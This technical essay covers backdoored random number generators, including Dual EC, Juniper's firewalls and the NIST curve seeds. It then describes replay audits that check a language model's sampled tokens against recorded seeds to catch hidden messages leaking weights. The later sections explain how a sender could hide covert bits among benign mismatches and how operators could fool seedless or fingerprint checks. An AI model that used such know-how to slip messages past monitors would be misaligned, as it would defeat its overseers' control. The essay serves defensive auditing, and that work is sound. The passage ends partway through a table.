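In *NIST SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* (2022), the cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen called the SP 800-22 test suite obsolete and possibly harmful. Saarinen found that the sample generators in the document's appendix pass the tests, although none is fit for modern cryptography. One produces each new bit by combining the previous bit with the bit 127 places earlier, so anyone who has seen 127 bits in a row can compute all the rest. Another has a state of only 31 bits, which allows about two billion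 starting points, few enough for a home computer to try them all. An attacker can therefore predict the output of either generator without a trapdoor. Saarinen also noted that standard cryptographic algorithms pass even with no secret seed, although anyone can then reproduce their output.

NIST (2022) agreed to revise the document and to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators.

### How far back a trapdoor can reach

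The trapdoor in Dual EC reveals only later outputs. Dodis and colleagues also built a generator whose trapdoor holder can use one output to work out any other, earlier or later, but this succeeds only about a quarter of the time. Their generator lacked *forward security*, the property that an intruder who steals the generator's current state cannot work out its earlier outputs. This raised the hope that a proof of forward security would rule out trapdoors that reveal earlier outputs.

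Degabriele and colleagues showed that forward security does not stop a trapdoor holder from recovering a generator's past outputs. They built two forward-secure generators in which the trapdoor holder can always recover the initial state from a single output, and then compute every past and future output. In the simpler design, each output is an encrypted copy of the state, and a one-way function advances the state. An ordinary intruder can't reverse this function, but the trapdoor holder can, because the function has its own trapdoor.

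As another safeguard, operating systems usually refresh the generator's state regularly with new unpredictable data, such as the timing of keystrokes or disk activity. A saboteur who doesn't know this data should be unable to work back from current outputs to those before the refresh. Degabriele and colleagues designed a generator that gets around this too. It keeps encrypted snapshots of its older states inside its current state and sometimes releases them as output. Someone with the trapdoor can then use one output to recover outputs from before several refreshes, again with a success rate of about a quarter. Against anyone without the trapdoor, the generator meets the strictest usual standard, which includes recovering its security after an intruder has learned the state.

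But the snapshots take up room, and Degabriele and colleagues proved that this limits any such backdoor. Suppose the generator has passed through m states, with enough fresh data between each and the next. Even with the trapdoor, unlimited computing power and one later output, the saboteur's remaining uncertainty about the whole set of states, in bits of min-entropy, is at least

> (m/2) × log₂(1/ε) − min(n, l)

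Here n is the state size in bits, l is the output size, and ε is roughly the best advantage an outsider can get against the generator. If ε is 2⁻¹²⁸, each state adds 64 bits of uncertainty. For a generator with a 256-bit state and 256-bit outputs, the bound is zero for four states and 384 bits for ten, so the chance of recovering all ten is at most 2⁻³⁸⁴.

This theorem covers only the recovery of all past states together. It doesn't settle whether the saboteur can recover just one, which might be enough to expose a key, and it doesn't cover outputs after future refreshes. Auditors can still check the size of the state, which is in the specification. A small state that is often refreshed with new data leaves less room for this kind of backdoor than a large one.

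### Cleaning up the output

An organisation that distrusts a generator should replace it, but this is not always possible. The generator may be part of a sealed chip, or a standard may require it. Dodis and colleagues therefore studied *immunizers*, which process a generator's outputs before anyone else sees them.

Hashing the generator's outputs does not disable the trapdoor if the saboteur knew in advance which hash function the user would apply. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns any input into a short scrambled string that nobody can practically reverse, so hashing hides the original outputs. But the saboteur can design the generator to favour outputs whose hashes carry, bit by bit, an encrypted copy of the generator's state. This copy looks random, so outsiders notice no bias. The attack works even against an ideal hash function, and against any other fixed processing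 that the saboteur could anticipate, such as throwing away most of each output.

The remedy is to add a *salt*, a random string that the user hashes together with each output. The salt can be public, but the user has to choose it after the saboteur has finished designing the generator. Dodis and colleagues proved that this works in the *random oracle model*, which treats the hash function as a truly random table that everyone can consult. They also proved it without that model, but only by assuming that the hash function has a strong and rather specialised security property.

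Their proof had to deal with a saboteur who might know a great deal about the outputs. It uses the fact that a generator that looks random to outsiders can't often give the same output for different seeds, since an outsider could notice this by running the generator again. Even the trapdoor holder therefore can't guess an exact output before seeing anything derived from it, and without the exact output, the salted hash looks random. The main term in their bound on the trapdoor holder's advantage is

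> q × a × √(δ + 2⁻ⁿ)

where q is the number of outputs, a is the number of hashes the attacker can compute, δ is the outsiders' advantage against the original generator, and n is the length of an output in bits. If δ is 2⁻¹²⁸ and n is 256, the square root is about 2⁻⁶⁴. An attacker who sees 1,024 outputs and computes about a trillion (2⁴⁰) hashes then has an advantage of at most about 1 in 16,000 from this term. At 2⁵⁴ hashes, the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing, although no matching attack follows from that.

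The processing must also be hard to undo. If the user scrambles the outputs with a block cipher (a reversible encryption method), an attacker who later learns the key can unscramble them.

Keeping the user's random string secret doesn't rescue every simple method. Take XOR, which compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ. If the user combines every output r with the same secret string k, the secret cancels out when the attacker combines two results:

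> (r₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (r₂ ⊕ k) = r₁ ⊕ r₂

Dodis and colleagues built a generator that leaks its state through these differences. A secretly keyed function whose results look random would protect the user, but a user who had one could generate random numbers with it directly and wouldn't need the suspect generator.

Later work on watermarks led to a stronger negative result. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) introduced random-looking strings that a key holder can still recognise after errors are introduced. *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (2024) describes the codes' original purpose as watermarking the output of generative AI, and points out that the simplest of them are also backdoored generators. If an immunizer only makes changes that the code tolerates, such as flipping a limited share of the bits, the key holder can almost always recognise a single output, even if the user's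 choice of changes stays secret.

### Combining two generators

A salt has to be random, trustworthy and chosen late enough, which may be hard to arrange. Ball and colleagues asked whether users could do without one by running the suspect generator twice, from independent seeds, and combining the outputs.

Ball and colleagues proved that XOR, which again looks like the natural choice, fails if an assumption made by the cryptographer Michael Alekhnovich is true. The assumption is that certain highly structured strings look random after a few of their bits are flipped. Combining two such strings by XOR gives another structured string with at most twice as many flipped bits, which a key holder can still recognise. In Ball and colleagues' example, the key holder's test comes out positive at least 5/7 of the time for the combined outputs, compared with half the time for random strings. Earlier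 theoretical work had suggested that XOR might be enough, but it relied on each generator keeping a lot of randomness hidden from the attacker, and a backdoored generator's outputs may hold very little uncertainty for someone with the trapdoor.

This result covers two runs of one generator with the same public parameters. It is not known whether XOR is safe for two generators from independent designers, say one from the United States and one from China. Ball and colleagues suspect it is unsafe, even if the designers cooperate only afterwards.

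Hashing the two outputs together does work in the random oracle model:

> Z = H(X, Y)

Neither run has access to the other's seed, so neither can predict the hash function's input. This prevents a saboteur from favouring outputs with convenient hashes. The guarantee holds even if the saboteur studied the hash function for an unlimited time beforehand and stored a limited amount of information about it in the trapdoor. The method requires two honestly generated, independent seeds but no salt.

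Anyone relying on this has to assume an idealised hash function. Ball and colleagues showed that the usual kind of security proof cannot remove that assumption for XOR, ordinary cryptographic hash functions, or any other method whose result depends strongly on both inputs. Such a proof would instead rest on an assumption that a successful attack could efficiently disprove, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers. They found a similar barrier for salted hashes, but still think practical immunizers probably exist.

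The hash function also has to be trustworthy. *Backdoored Hash Functions* (Fischlin, Janson and Mazaheri, 2018) studies what happens when a saboteur has tampered with the hash function too, and warns that it would be naive to think such attempts ended with Dual EC. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) suggests using the suspect generator to send challenges to a quantum device, which responds with certifiably random numbers. This method's security depends on the device neither holding the trapdoor nor communicating with the outside world.

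### Checking the design

Since the outputs of a good backdoored generator don't reveal the backdoor, an auditor has to examine the generator's design. Backdoored generators are linked to public-key encryption, which nobody knows how to build from one-way functions alone. A generator made only from symmetric components, such as hash functions and block ciphers, is therefore less likely to contain a backdoor. Dodis and colleagues see this as an explanation for why nobody has reported a backdoored generator of that type.

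Saarinen advises reviewers that a public-key trapdoor function is often a warning sign where symmetric cryptography would do, because a generator needs only one-way functions. It isn't proof of sabotage, however. The Micali-Schnorr generator, which is part of an international standard, uses the public-key system RSA, and someone may well know the secret factors behind its recommended parameters. But *On the Possibility of a Backdoor in the Micali-Schnorr Generator* (Davis, Green and colleagues, 2023) showed that the construction would remain secure even if RSA were replaced with an idealised scrambling function that anyone could reverse. Knowing how to reverse RSA is therefore not enough, and a backdoor would have to exploit RSA's particular algebra. According to NIST's *Random Number Generation Using DRBGs* (2025), its currently recommended generators use hash functions and block ciphers.

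If a design depends on special parameters, the auditor needs to know where they came from. Cryptographers often use "nothing up my sleeve" numbers, which come from a public recipe that leaves the designer little freedom. In 2016, *Cliptography* formalized this idea and used it to construct a generator that has no backdoor even if the saboteur supplies all the cryptographic components. This generator does not need the honestly generated random key that Dodis and colleagues required. For Dual EC, a simple recipe would be to hash a published phrase to derive Q. Anyone could repeat the calculation, and the designer could not have started from a secret d.

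## What the record of suspect random number generators shows

A good backdoor leaves no trace in a generator's outputs, but people have still found suspicious designs and, in one case, deliberate tampering. Four cases show what made people suspicious and what it took to settle whether they were right. Three involve generators, and the fourth involves the fixed constants behind some widely used elliptic curves.

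### Dual EC

Dual EC's point Q could have come from a public recipe, and someone suggested this before the generator became a standard. In October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST, who was working on the draft, asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a workshop that July, replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key is the secret number d. Johnson added that the NSA had rejected the idea of a public recipe and that he could not discuss it in public.

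These emails became public only in 2014. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces the generator's history using them and other released documents. Two researchers at the company Certicom had found the attack by January 2005, and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it to the American standards committee that year. The NSA responded that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". NIST then added instructions for users who wanted to generate their own points, but advised against doing so. Products that used other points could not get government certification.

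In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen showed that the generator's output was more biased than the designers had admitted, and in May two researchers in Eindhoven improved on his attack. Outputting far fewer bits at each step would have stopped these attacks. Bernstein and colleagues point out that it would also have closed the backdoor, which nobody had yet discussed publicly. NIST published the standard in June 2006 without fixing the bias.

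The public warning came in August 2007, in a short conference talk titled *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* (Shumow and Ferguson, 2007). Shumow and Ferguson had chosen their own secret number, replaced Q with a matching point and run the generator. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify its internal state. They stressed that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor, since they did not know how Q had been chosen. That November, *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (Schneier, 2007), an article in Wired, brought the warning to a wider audience. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and kept the generator in the standard.

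In September 2013, the New York Times reported that classified NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Most cryptographers had considered Dual EC dead since 2007, but dozens of commercial software libraries still included it, and it was the default in RSA Security's BSAFE library. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. NIST withdrew the generator in April 2014, almost ten years after Johnson's presentation.

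Anyone with the published specification could have worked out that a trapdoor was possible, but evidence that the NSA had put one there on purpose came from a leak. That evidence is incomplete, because nobody has published the number d for the standard's points.

### How usable the trapdoor was

A trapdoor holder also needs to see enough raw output. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, tested whether ordinary encrypted web connections reveal enough. TLS, the protocol that protects these connections, begins with an exchange in which the server sends some random numbers unencrypted and uses others to make secret keys. The researchers replaced the points in four software libraries with points whose secret number they knew, then tried to recover the keys from recorded traffic.

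They succeeded with all four, after repairing one of them. The worst-case times on a small computing cluster varied widely:

| Library | Worst-case time to recover the generator's state |
|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE, C version | About 2 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE, Java version | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | 63 minutes with earlier connections, 183 minutes from one connection alone |
| OpenSSL, repaired | About 1 second if the attacker knows the extra data mixed into the state; 83 minutes or more otherwise |

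Small programming choices caused most of the variation. The C version of BSAFE saved leftover random bytes for the next request, so the numbers it sent out formed a long unbroken run of output. The Java version revealed only 28 consecutive bytes, so an attacker had many more possibilities to try. A bug stopped OpenSSL's version of Dual EC from running at all, although it had passed government certification. Checkoway and colleagues took the bug as a sign that perhaps nobody had ever used that version.

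Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in May 2014 that he had challenged critics to generate their own parameters and demonstrate a real attack, and that none had. Checkoway and colleagues had posted such a demonstration in April. Their attack shows what a trapdoor holder could do, but not that anyone did it. An internet scan found the Java version's fingerprint on only 386 of 8 million servers.

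Some of the design history is suspicious but has an innocent explanation. In March 2007, NIST added a step at the end of each call to the generator. The official reason was to prevent someone who stole the generator's current state from recovering the previous output. The step also made the backdoor work in cases where fresh data mixed into the state would have blocked it. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler change that would have given the same protection without repairing the backdoor.

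### Juniper's firewalls

The best evidence that someone exploited Dual EC comes from Juniper Networks' NetScreen firewalls, which protected private connections for customers including the US government. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reconstructed what happened by reverse-engineering dozens of versions of the firewall's software.

Juniper added Dual EC in October 2008, with its own Q in place of the standard one. After the 2013 disclosures, the company reassured customers that its software also passed Dual EC's output through a second generator, so outsiders would never see the raw numbers. But the second generator never ran. Its loop was supposed to run while a counter was at 31 or below, but the Dual EC routine used the same counter and left it at 32.

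The 2008 release also lengthened the random number that the firewall sent at the start of a connection, from 20 bytes to 32. An eavesdropper needs a 32-byte value to recover the generator's state. The shorter number left 12 of those bytes unknown, with 2⁹⁶ possibilities, far too many to try. The longer number revealed 30 of the 32 bytes, which left 65,536 possibilities.

In 2012 someone gained access to Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with another point. A built-in self-test ran the generator from a known starting point and compared its output with a stored answer. The intruder changed that answer too, so the test still passed. A replay check of a language model could miss tampering in the same way if the auditor's trusted copy used constants or expected answers taken from the system under investigation.

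Juniper shipped the altered software for more than three years. In December 2015 it announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised code that could let an attacker decrypt connections, but gave few details. Outside researchers compared the repaired software with older versions. As CIO reported, they soon noticed that the repair had restored one parameter to its earlier value, and the security researcher Ralf-Philipp Weinmann identified that parameter as Q.

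Checkoway and colleagues confirmed the danger by buying a Juniper firewall, installing a Q with a secret number they knew, and decrypting test connections from recorded traffic. They concluded that no test of the outputs could have revealed the 2012 change, because the new outputs were cryptographically indistinguishable from the old ones. By contrast, researchers had discovered an earlier flaw in the random numbers of Debian, a version of Linux, by observing its output. That flaw did not depend on a secret key, and anyone who examined the output could find it.

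The shared counter was hard to spot even with the software available. Several experienced researchers who suspected a bug in that routine missed it before Willem Pinckaers found it. The laboratory that certified the product had missed it too.

Checkoway and colleagues could not establish who made the change, how Juniper had chosen its original Q, or whether anyone knew the secret number behind it. Juniper's first repair restored the original Q. The company agreed to remove Dual EC only after press coverage of the researchers' findings.

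### Micali-Schnorr

The Micali-Schnorr generator appeared in the same drafts as Dual EC, and the NSA promoted both. The American committee dropped Micali-Schnorr in 2005, but Davis and colleagues reported in 2023 that it was still in the international standard. They knew of no product that used it.

Suspicion of Micali-Schnorr centres on its recommended parameters, which are large numbers, each the product of two secret primes. Whoever generated them chose the primes and so knew the factors, whereas the designer of Dual EC could in principle have chosen Q without learning d. Correspondence released under freedom of information law suggests that the NSA generated the Micali-Schnorr parameters, but the standard does not document their origin.

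An eavesdropper who knows the factors still needs the full result of the RSA calculation to reverse it, and with the default settings the generator outputs only about a third of the bits. For a 1,024-bit parameter, more than 680 bits are missing, compared with 16 for Dual EC, and that is too many to guess.

Davis and colleagues looked for a shortcut in RSA's algebra and found one for a simpler RSA generator that was never part of a standard. A designer can choose the primes so that the outputs obey a hidden recurring relationship, then use that relationship to recover the generator's state. They could not make the same approach work for Micali-Schnorr, whose equations had far too many terms to solve, but they did break a variant that uses a different number system.

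They also found a weakness in the standard itself. Users can choose the exponent, the power to which the generator raises its state, and some permitted choices let an attacker recover the state from a single block of output. This attack would work against the type of connection that Juniper's firewalls protected, but it requires a specially chosen exponent instead of the default, 3.

Davis and colleagues could neither construct a practical backdoor for the standard's recommended parameters nor rule one out, although cryptographers had been asking about this since at least 2013. The standard allows worried users to generate their own parameters.

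### The elliptic-curve seeds

The last case ended much better for the suspects. In 2000, NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, including P-256, which now helps secure much of the web. Each curve came with a 20-byte constant called a seed. Hashing this seed gives a value that determines the shape of the curve. Unlike the seed of a language model's sampler, it doesn't start a sequence of random numbers.

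Anyone can repeat the hashing, but this doesn't show where the constant came from. A designer who knew of a secret weakness in some curves could have tried constants until one produced a weak curve. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the NSA supplied the constants without explanation. The usual story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Nobody could remember the exact words, and Solinas died in 2023. In 2019, NIST responded to a freedom of information request that it had no relevant documents, according to correspondence on MuckRock's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*.

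In October 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude model had found how the constants were generated. They came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator included with many operating systems, started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote his own version of the procedure and got the same constants. He had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier.

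The procedure takes 20 bytes at a time from the generator and tries each group as a constant until one gives a suitable curve. For P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published constant was the 1,842nd the program tried.

This leaves a saboteur few options. Valsorda generously supposes that the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves after it. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶, so the NSA would have had about 2³⁰ options, or roughly a billion. In 2017, Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a way to target a hypothetical class of weak curves, but it needed 2⁷⁰ options, about a trillion times as many. With only a billion, a saboteur could expect to find a weak curve only if at least about one curve in a billion were weak, and decades of research have found no sign of such a weakness.

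The program seems to have skipped about half the suitable constants. For P-256, for example, the 876th constant would also have worked. Valsorda suspects a bug or an extra check that used up some of the random numbers, but no explanation he tried fits well. His estimate already accounts for the possibility that somebody chose among the suitable curves.

The NSA's method was traceable because it was a poor source of randomness, and an investigator can try every second in a two-year period. If the agency had used a high-quality source and kept no record, the constants would have been chosen just as innocently, but nobody could have reconstructed them. The same could happen with an AI company's seeds if it picks them honestly but doesn't document how.

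### How investigators settled the suspicions

| Case | What raised suspicion | What provided the best answer | How long it took | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual EC | A constant of unknown origin | Leaked NSA memos | 9 years from the first public presentation | Classified documents |
| Juniper | An internal code review | Comparison of software versions | More than 3 years from the change | Source code to find it, released software to explain it |
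| Micali-Schnorr | Parameters with secret factors | Nothing decisive | Unresolved after 18 years in the standard | Published specification |
| Curve seeds | Constants of unknown origin | Recreating them from clock times | 26 years from publication | Published constants |

Output tests did not settle any of these cases. They found the bias in Dual EC, which was a good reason to reject the generator, but an honestly chosen Q would have produced the same bias. The useful clues came from constants, code and documents. Researchers could show that a trapdoor was possible by inspecting a design, as Shumow and Ferguson did, but to find out whether anyone had planted one, they needed evidence about how the constants were chosen.

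Outsiders could do this work because they had a published standard or a copy of the software. Customers of a commercial AI service usually have neither its sampling code nor the details of its random number generator. Even an auditor who gets both would need to know that they match what runs on the servers, because a company's account of its generator can be wrong, as Juniper's published one was.

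Undiscovered backdoors leave no case reports, so these cases can't show how often investigators catch backdoors. Juniper's three-year delay doesn't indicate how long discovery usually takes either, because any average would leave out changes that are still hidden. Davis and colleagues note that researchers learned of several Dual EC products only by chance, long after NIST had withdrawn the generator. Dual EC was also slow, biased and openly dependent on an unexplained constant, so it attracted far more scrutiny than a better-designed backdoor would have.

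Proof of intent is even rarer. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *The strange story of "Extended Random"* that leaks like Edward Snowden's are uncommon, and that investigators never really get absolute proof and have to look for patterns of unlikely coincidences.

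## Experiments that replay a response with its recorded seed

A replay check shows the auditor which token each draw should have produced. To hide a message in the draws, a sender has to replace some of these tokens, and the auditor can see each replacement as a mismatch.

That would be conclusive if a second run of the model always gave the same result. It nearly always does, but an honest server occasionally sends a token that the auditor's copy would not have chosen. Such a *benign mismatch* can look just like a deliberate one, so a patient sender could hide deliberate mismatches among the benign ones. In two linked papers from November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues and Rinberg and colleagues measured how much benign mismatches help a sender hide. Four researchers worked on both papers, so they aren't independent evidence.

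### Why honest replays disagree

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model does an enormous number of additions for every token, and small rounding differences end up in the logits.

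The order of the additions depends largely on how many requests the server is handling, because it processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up the sums. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis in which the company Thinking Machines Lab identifies this varying load as the main reason services give different answers to identical requests. The order also changes with the chip, the software version and the way a model is split across several chips.

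Mixture-of-experts models add another source of noise. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts process a token. Because each expert has limited capacity, the choice can also depend on other users' tokens in the same batch.

Rounding error usually doesn't change which token is chosen, because the winning token is ahead by more than the error. *MarginGate* (2026), a paper on making model outputs repeatable, found that changes in batch size rarely flipped a token, and did so where the top logits were nearly tied. Its method made Llama 3.1 8B fully repeatable by double-checking only the 19% of steps where the top logits were closest. Those tests used greedy decoding, which involves no random draw.

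A single flipped token can still change the rest of a response, since every later token depends on it. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding and produced 80 different responses.

Rinberg and colleagues asked a commercial service, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, for 1,000 responses to one prompt, all with the same seed, and merged them into a tree that branches wherever responses diverge. About 95% of the points in the tree had only one continuation, and nearly all the others had two. When they repeated this with Llama 3.1 8B on their own hardware, 99.8% of the points had only one. They attribute the difference to the conditions of a busy hosted service, though the two models also differ.

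Engineers can remove much of this noise. Thinking Machines Lab has shown how to get identical results at any batch size, provided the model, software and chip stay the same. An auditor could then check that the replayed tokens are identical to the original ones. But services often mix several types of chip and write their own software, so Karvonen and colleagues expect that auditors will still have to tolerate some noise.

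### How to score a token

Counting mismatches treats a near tie in the same way as a blatant substitution. Karvonen and colleagues' method, *Token-DiFR* (short for "divergence from reference"), measures how far the served token was from winning. The auditor needs the prompt, the response, the seed, the sampling settings and a trusted copy of the model. There are four steps:

1. Feed the prompt and the complete response into the trusted copy. The model returns logits for every position, each based on the text that the service actually sent.
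2. Use the seed to recreate the Gumbel noise for every position.
3. Add the noise to the logits and find the token with the highest total.
4. Subtract the served token's total from the highest total.

The trusted copy has to read the service's response rather than write its own. If it wrote "grey" where the service had written "blue", it would be continuing a different sentence, and most of the later tokens could differ for that reason alone. Reading is also faster than writing, often by a factor of three to five, because the model can process all the positions at once.

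The result of the last step is the gap:

> gap = (z_best + T × g_best) − (z_served + T × g_served)

Here z is a token's logit, g is its noise and T is the temperature. (Multiplying the noise by T picks the same winner as dividing the logits by T.)

Suppose there are three possible tokens and the temperature is 1:

| Token | Logit | Probability without the seed | Noise from the seed | Total | Gap if served |
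|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 57% | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Second | 1.5 | 35% | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Third | 0.0 | 8% | −0.3 | −0.3 | 2.7 |

With the recorded seed, the service should choose the second token. If it sent the first, an auditor without the seed would find nothing odd, since the first was the most likely of the three. An auditor with the seed would see that it was the wrong token, but a numerical difference of only 0.3 between the two machines would explain it. The difference would have to be 2.7 to explain the third token.

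How suspicious a gap is depends on how often honest servers produce one that large. When Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with the same chip and software for the original response and the replay, 99.9% of honest tokens had a gap of 0.12 or less, so a gap of 0.3 would be unusual. But about one honest token in 10,000 had a gap above 1.9, and about one in 100,000 had a gap above 4.3. A gap of 2.7 or more would therefore occur between 10 and 100 times in a million honest tokens, which is too often for one such gap to prove anything by itself.

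These figures leave out the most extreme cases, which come from top-p trimming. When a token narrowly makes the service's top-p list but narrowly misses the auditor's, the auditor's copy rules it out and the gap is infinite. This happened to about 4 in 10,000 of the Llama tokens generated honestly. Karvonen and colleagues therefore cap the gap, average it over many tokens and compare the average with results from servers they know to be honest.

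A similar method works for services that use the inverse probability transform. The score depends on how close the random number is to the served token's range. Suppose "blue" has the range from 0.5 to 0.75 and "grey" has the range just below it. If the random number is 0.62, slight changes in the probabilities make no difference. If it is 0.501, a slight change could easily lead an honest server to send "grey" instead.

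### What the replays detected

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models on 2,000 prompts, with up to 512 tokens per response. They ran each model correctly on different chips and with different software, and then introduced deliberate faults. The share of tokens that matched on replay was:

| How the service ran the model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chip and software as the auditor | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |
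| Model split across four chips | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Older type of chip | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Different software | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

Karvonen and colleagues summarise the match rate as over 98%, which is true of the two smaller models but not of Qwen3-30B-A3B when it ran on the older chip or with different software. Qwen3-30B-A3B is the only mixture-of-experts model of the three, but the researchers could not tell whether its architecture or the software caused the extra noise.

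The wrong-seed test is the most relevant to hidden messages, because a sender who ignored the recorded seed and made a fresh choice at every position would look much like a server with the wrong seed. At least three-quarters of the tokens still matched in this test, since one token is nearly certain to be chosen at most positions, whatever the noise. The mismatches among the other tokens were enough to reveal the wrong seed quickly.

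The researchers measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a faulty batch of tokens scores worse than an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the AUC for detecting a wrong seed was 0.9999 with 100 tokens, about a paragraph of text.

Another test simulated a company that saves money by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. With 300 tokens, the AUC was 0.9993, which is the basis for the claim that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit compression within 300 tokens. The figure falls to 0.977 if the auditor accepts false alarms on at most 1% of honest batches. With 1,000 tokens, detection was essentially perfect by either measure.

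Mismatched hardware mainly makes small faults harder to detect. If an auditor must accept results from several types of chip, the range of honest scores widens and can include slight deviations. Under these conditions, Token-DiFR still detected wrong seeds and 4-bit compression in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but it could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens. A few thousand tokens were enough to distinguish them when both sides used the same chip and software.

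In one simulated bug, the sampler ignored the model's probabilities at 1% of positions and picked at random between the two most likely tokens. With mixed hardware, the average gap did not reveal this bug in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a score that counted only the most extreme gaps detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. This is encouraging, but a hidden sender, unlike a bug, would try to avoid large gaps.

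Karvonen and colleagues also tried the seedless test that averages how surprising the tokens are. A company that secretly used compressed weights could defeat it by lowering the temperature until the average looked normal. The test then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the compression.

Checking the model's internal activity cannot replace checking the random draw. Karvonen and colleagues also built a version in which the server sends short fingerprints of its internal calculations along with the text. This version detected 4-bit compression from only two tokens. But a dishonest operator could write any text, run the correct model over it and send matching fingerprints. With false alarms limited to 1%, the fingerprints detected a wrong seed no better than chance.

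### A game against an intruder

Most of these tests concern faults and cost-cutting. Rinberg and colleagues consider an intruder who knows how the check works and wants to leak as much as possible without setting it off. They describe the contest as a game:

1. The intruder and an outside accomplice agree on a plan.
2. The game draws a random seed and a random string of n bits, which stands for the model's weights.
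3. The intruder receives both and writes a response.
4. The warden examines the response and the seed. If the warden flags the response, the attackers lose.
5. Otherwise, the accomplice reads the response and wins by naming the whole string correctly.

Attackers who guess blindly win with probability 1 in 2ⁿ. A warden counts as secure if attackers can hardly do better than this and the warden seldom flags honest responses. Without the second condition, a warden who flagged every response would count as secure.

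In practice, the warden would be a *verification server* that replays a random sample of logged responses on its trusted copy of the model. Security staff would investigate any large discrepancies. The operator could also hold responses back until they pass, or check them afterwards and restrict the traffic of suspicious users and machines. The server can run simple code on an isolated machine because it only processes finished text and no customer is waiting for it.

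Rinberg and colleagues prove three limits on how much an intruder can leak without being flagged.

The most general limit on a leak is the earlier rule that the attackers can't have more possible messages than there are responses the warden would accept. It holds even if the accomplice knows the seed. If the warden accepts at most 2ʳⁿ responses of n tokens, the leak is at most r bits per token. When r is 2, for example, the warden accepts at most four one-token responses and sixteen two-token responses. The theorem also gives a formula for false alarms, but at any threshold strict enough to limit a leak, the formula allows a rate of 100%, so the actual rate has to be measured in experiments.

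The other two limits apply when the accomplice doesn't know the seed, and they use a simplified picture of the noise. Based on their tests, Rinberg and colleagues suppose that 98% of positions have one acceptable token and the other 2% have two. A position with one option can carry nothing, and a position with two can carry one bit, so the average is

> 0.98 × log₂ 1 + 0.02 × log₂ 2 = 0.02 bits per token

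A 500-token response could then carry about 10 bits, compared with 750 in the earlier example without a replay check.

One of the theorems proves this figure, plus a small margin, under three conditions:

- **The seed is longer than the response.** Otherwise, the intruder might be able to pass the seed to the accomplice. For 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the seed would need about 8,300 bits.
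- **The random numbers for each token depend on the tokens before it.** The intruder then can't work out in advance where the free choices will be.
- **The intruder has little time to search.** With enough time, an intruder could try many versions of a response and send one with unusually many free choices. The operator could prevent this by requiring the server to send tokens at a minimum rate.

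The remaining theorem assumes a stricter arrangement, in which a trusted system releases the random numbers one token at a time, so the intruder has to commit to each token before seeing the numbers for the next. Rinberg and colleagues present this as the tighter limit, but their printed formula gives about 0.86 bits per token for the same noise, 43 times the supposedly looser limit.

The formula seems to count every forced token as wrong. A channel that is wrong 98% of the time carries a lot of information, because the receiver can reverse every bit. But with two options, a forced token should be right half the time by chance. The same calculation then gives about 0.0003 bits per token, which fits the description much better.

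Rinberg and colleagues warn that the simplified picture may not hold against a determined attacker. Positions with two acceptable tokens may cluster, and some prompts may produce many more than average.

### How much could still leak

Rinberg and colleagues measured how much hidden information a response could still carry, without building an attack. They took 500 prompts from a collection of real conversations and generated responses of up to 500 tokens with four open models, the largest being Qwen3-30B-A3B. At each position, they counted the tokens that the warden would accept and took the logarithm of that number. The sum of these logarithms limits how much information any attack, known or unknown, can send without the warden noticing.

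Their score had a flaw, however. It gave about 0.1% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's honest tokens the worst possible rating, level with a large number of absurd ones. Most honest tokens were among the model's top 16 by raw logit, so the researchers added a check of each token's rank. In their main results, the cutoff was the top 8, and every token fell into one of three classes:

| Class | Score | Rank by logit | Most it can leak |
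|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Passes | Any | Log₂ of the number of acceptable tokens |
| Suspicious | Fails | Within the top 8 | 3 bits |
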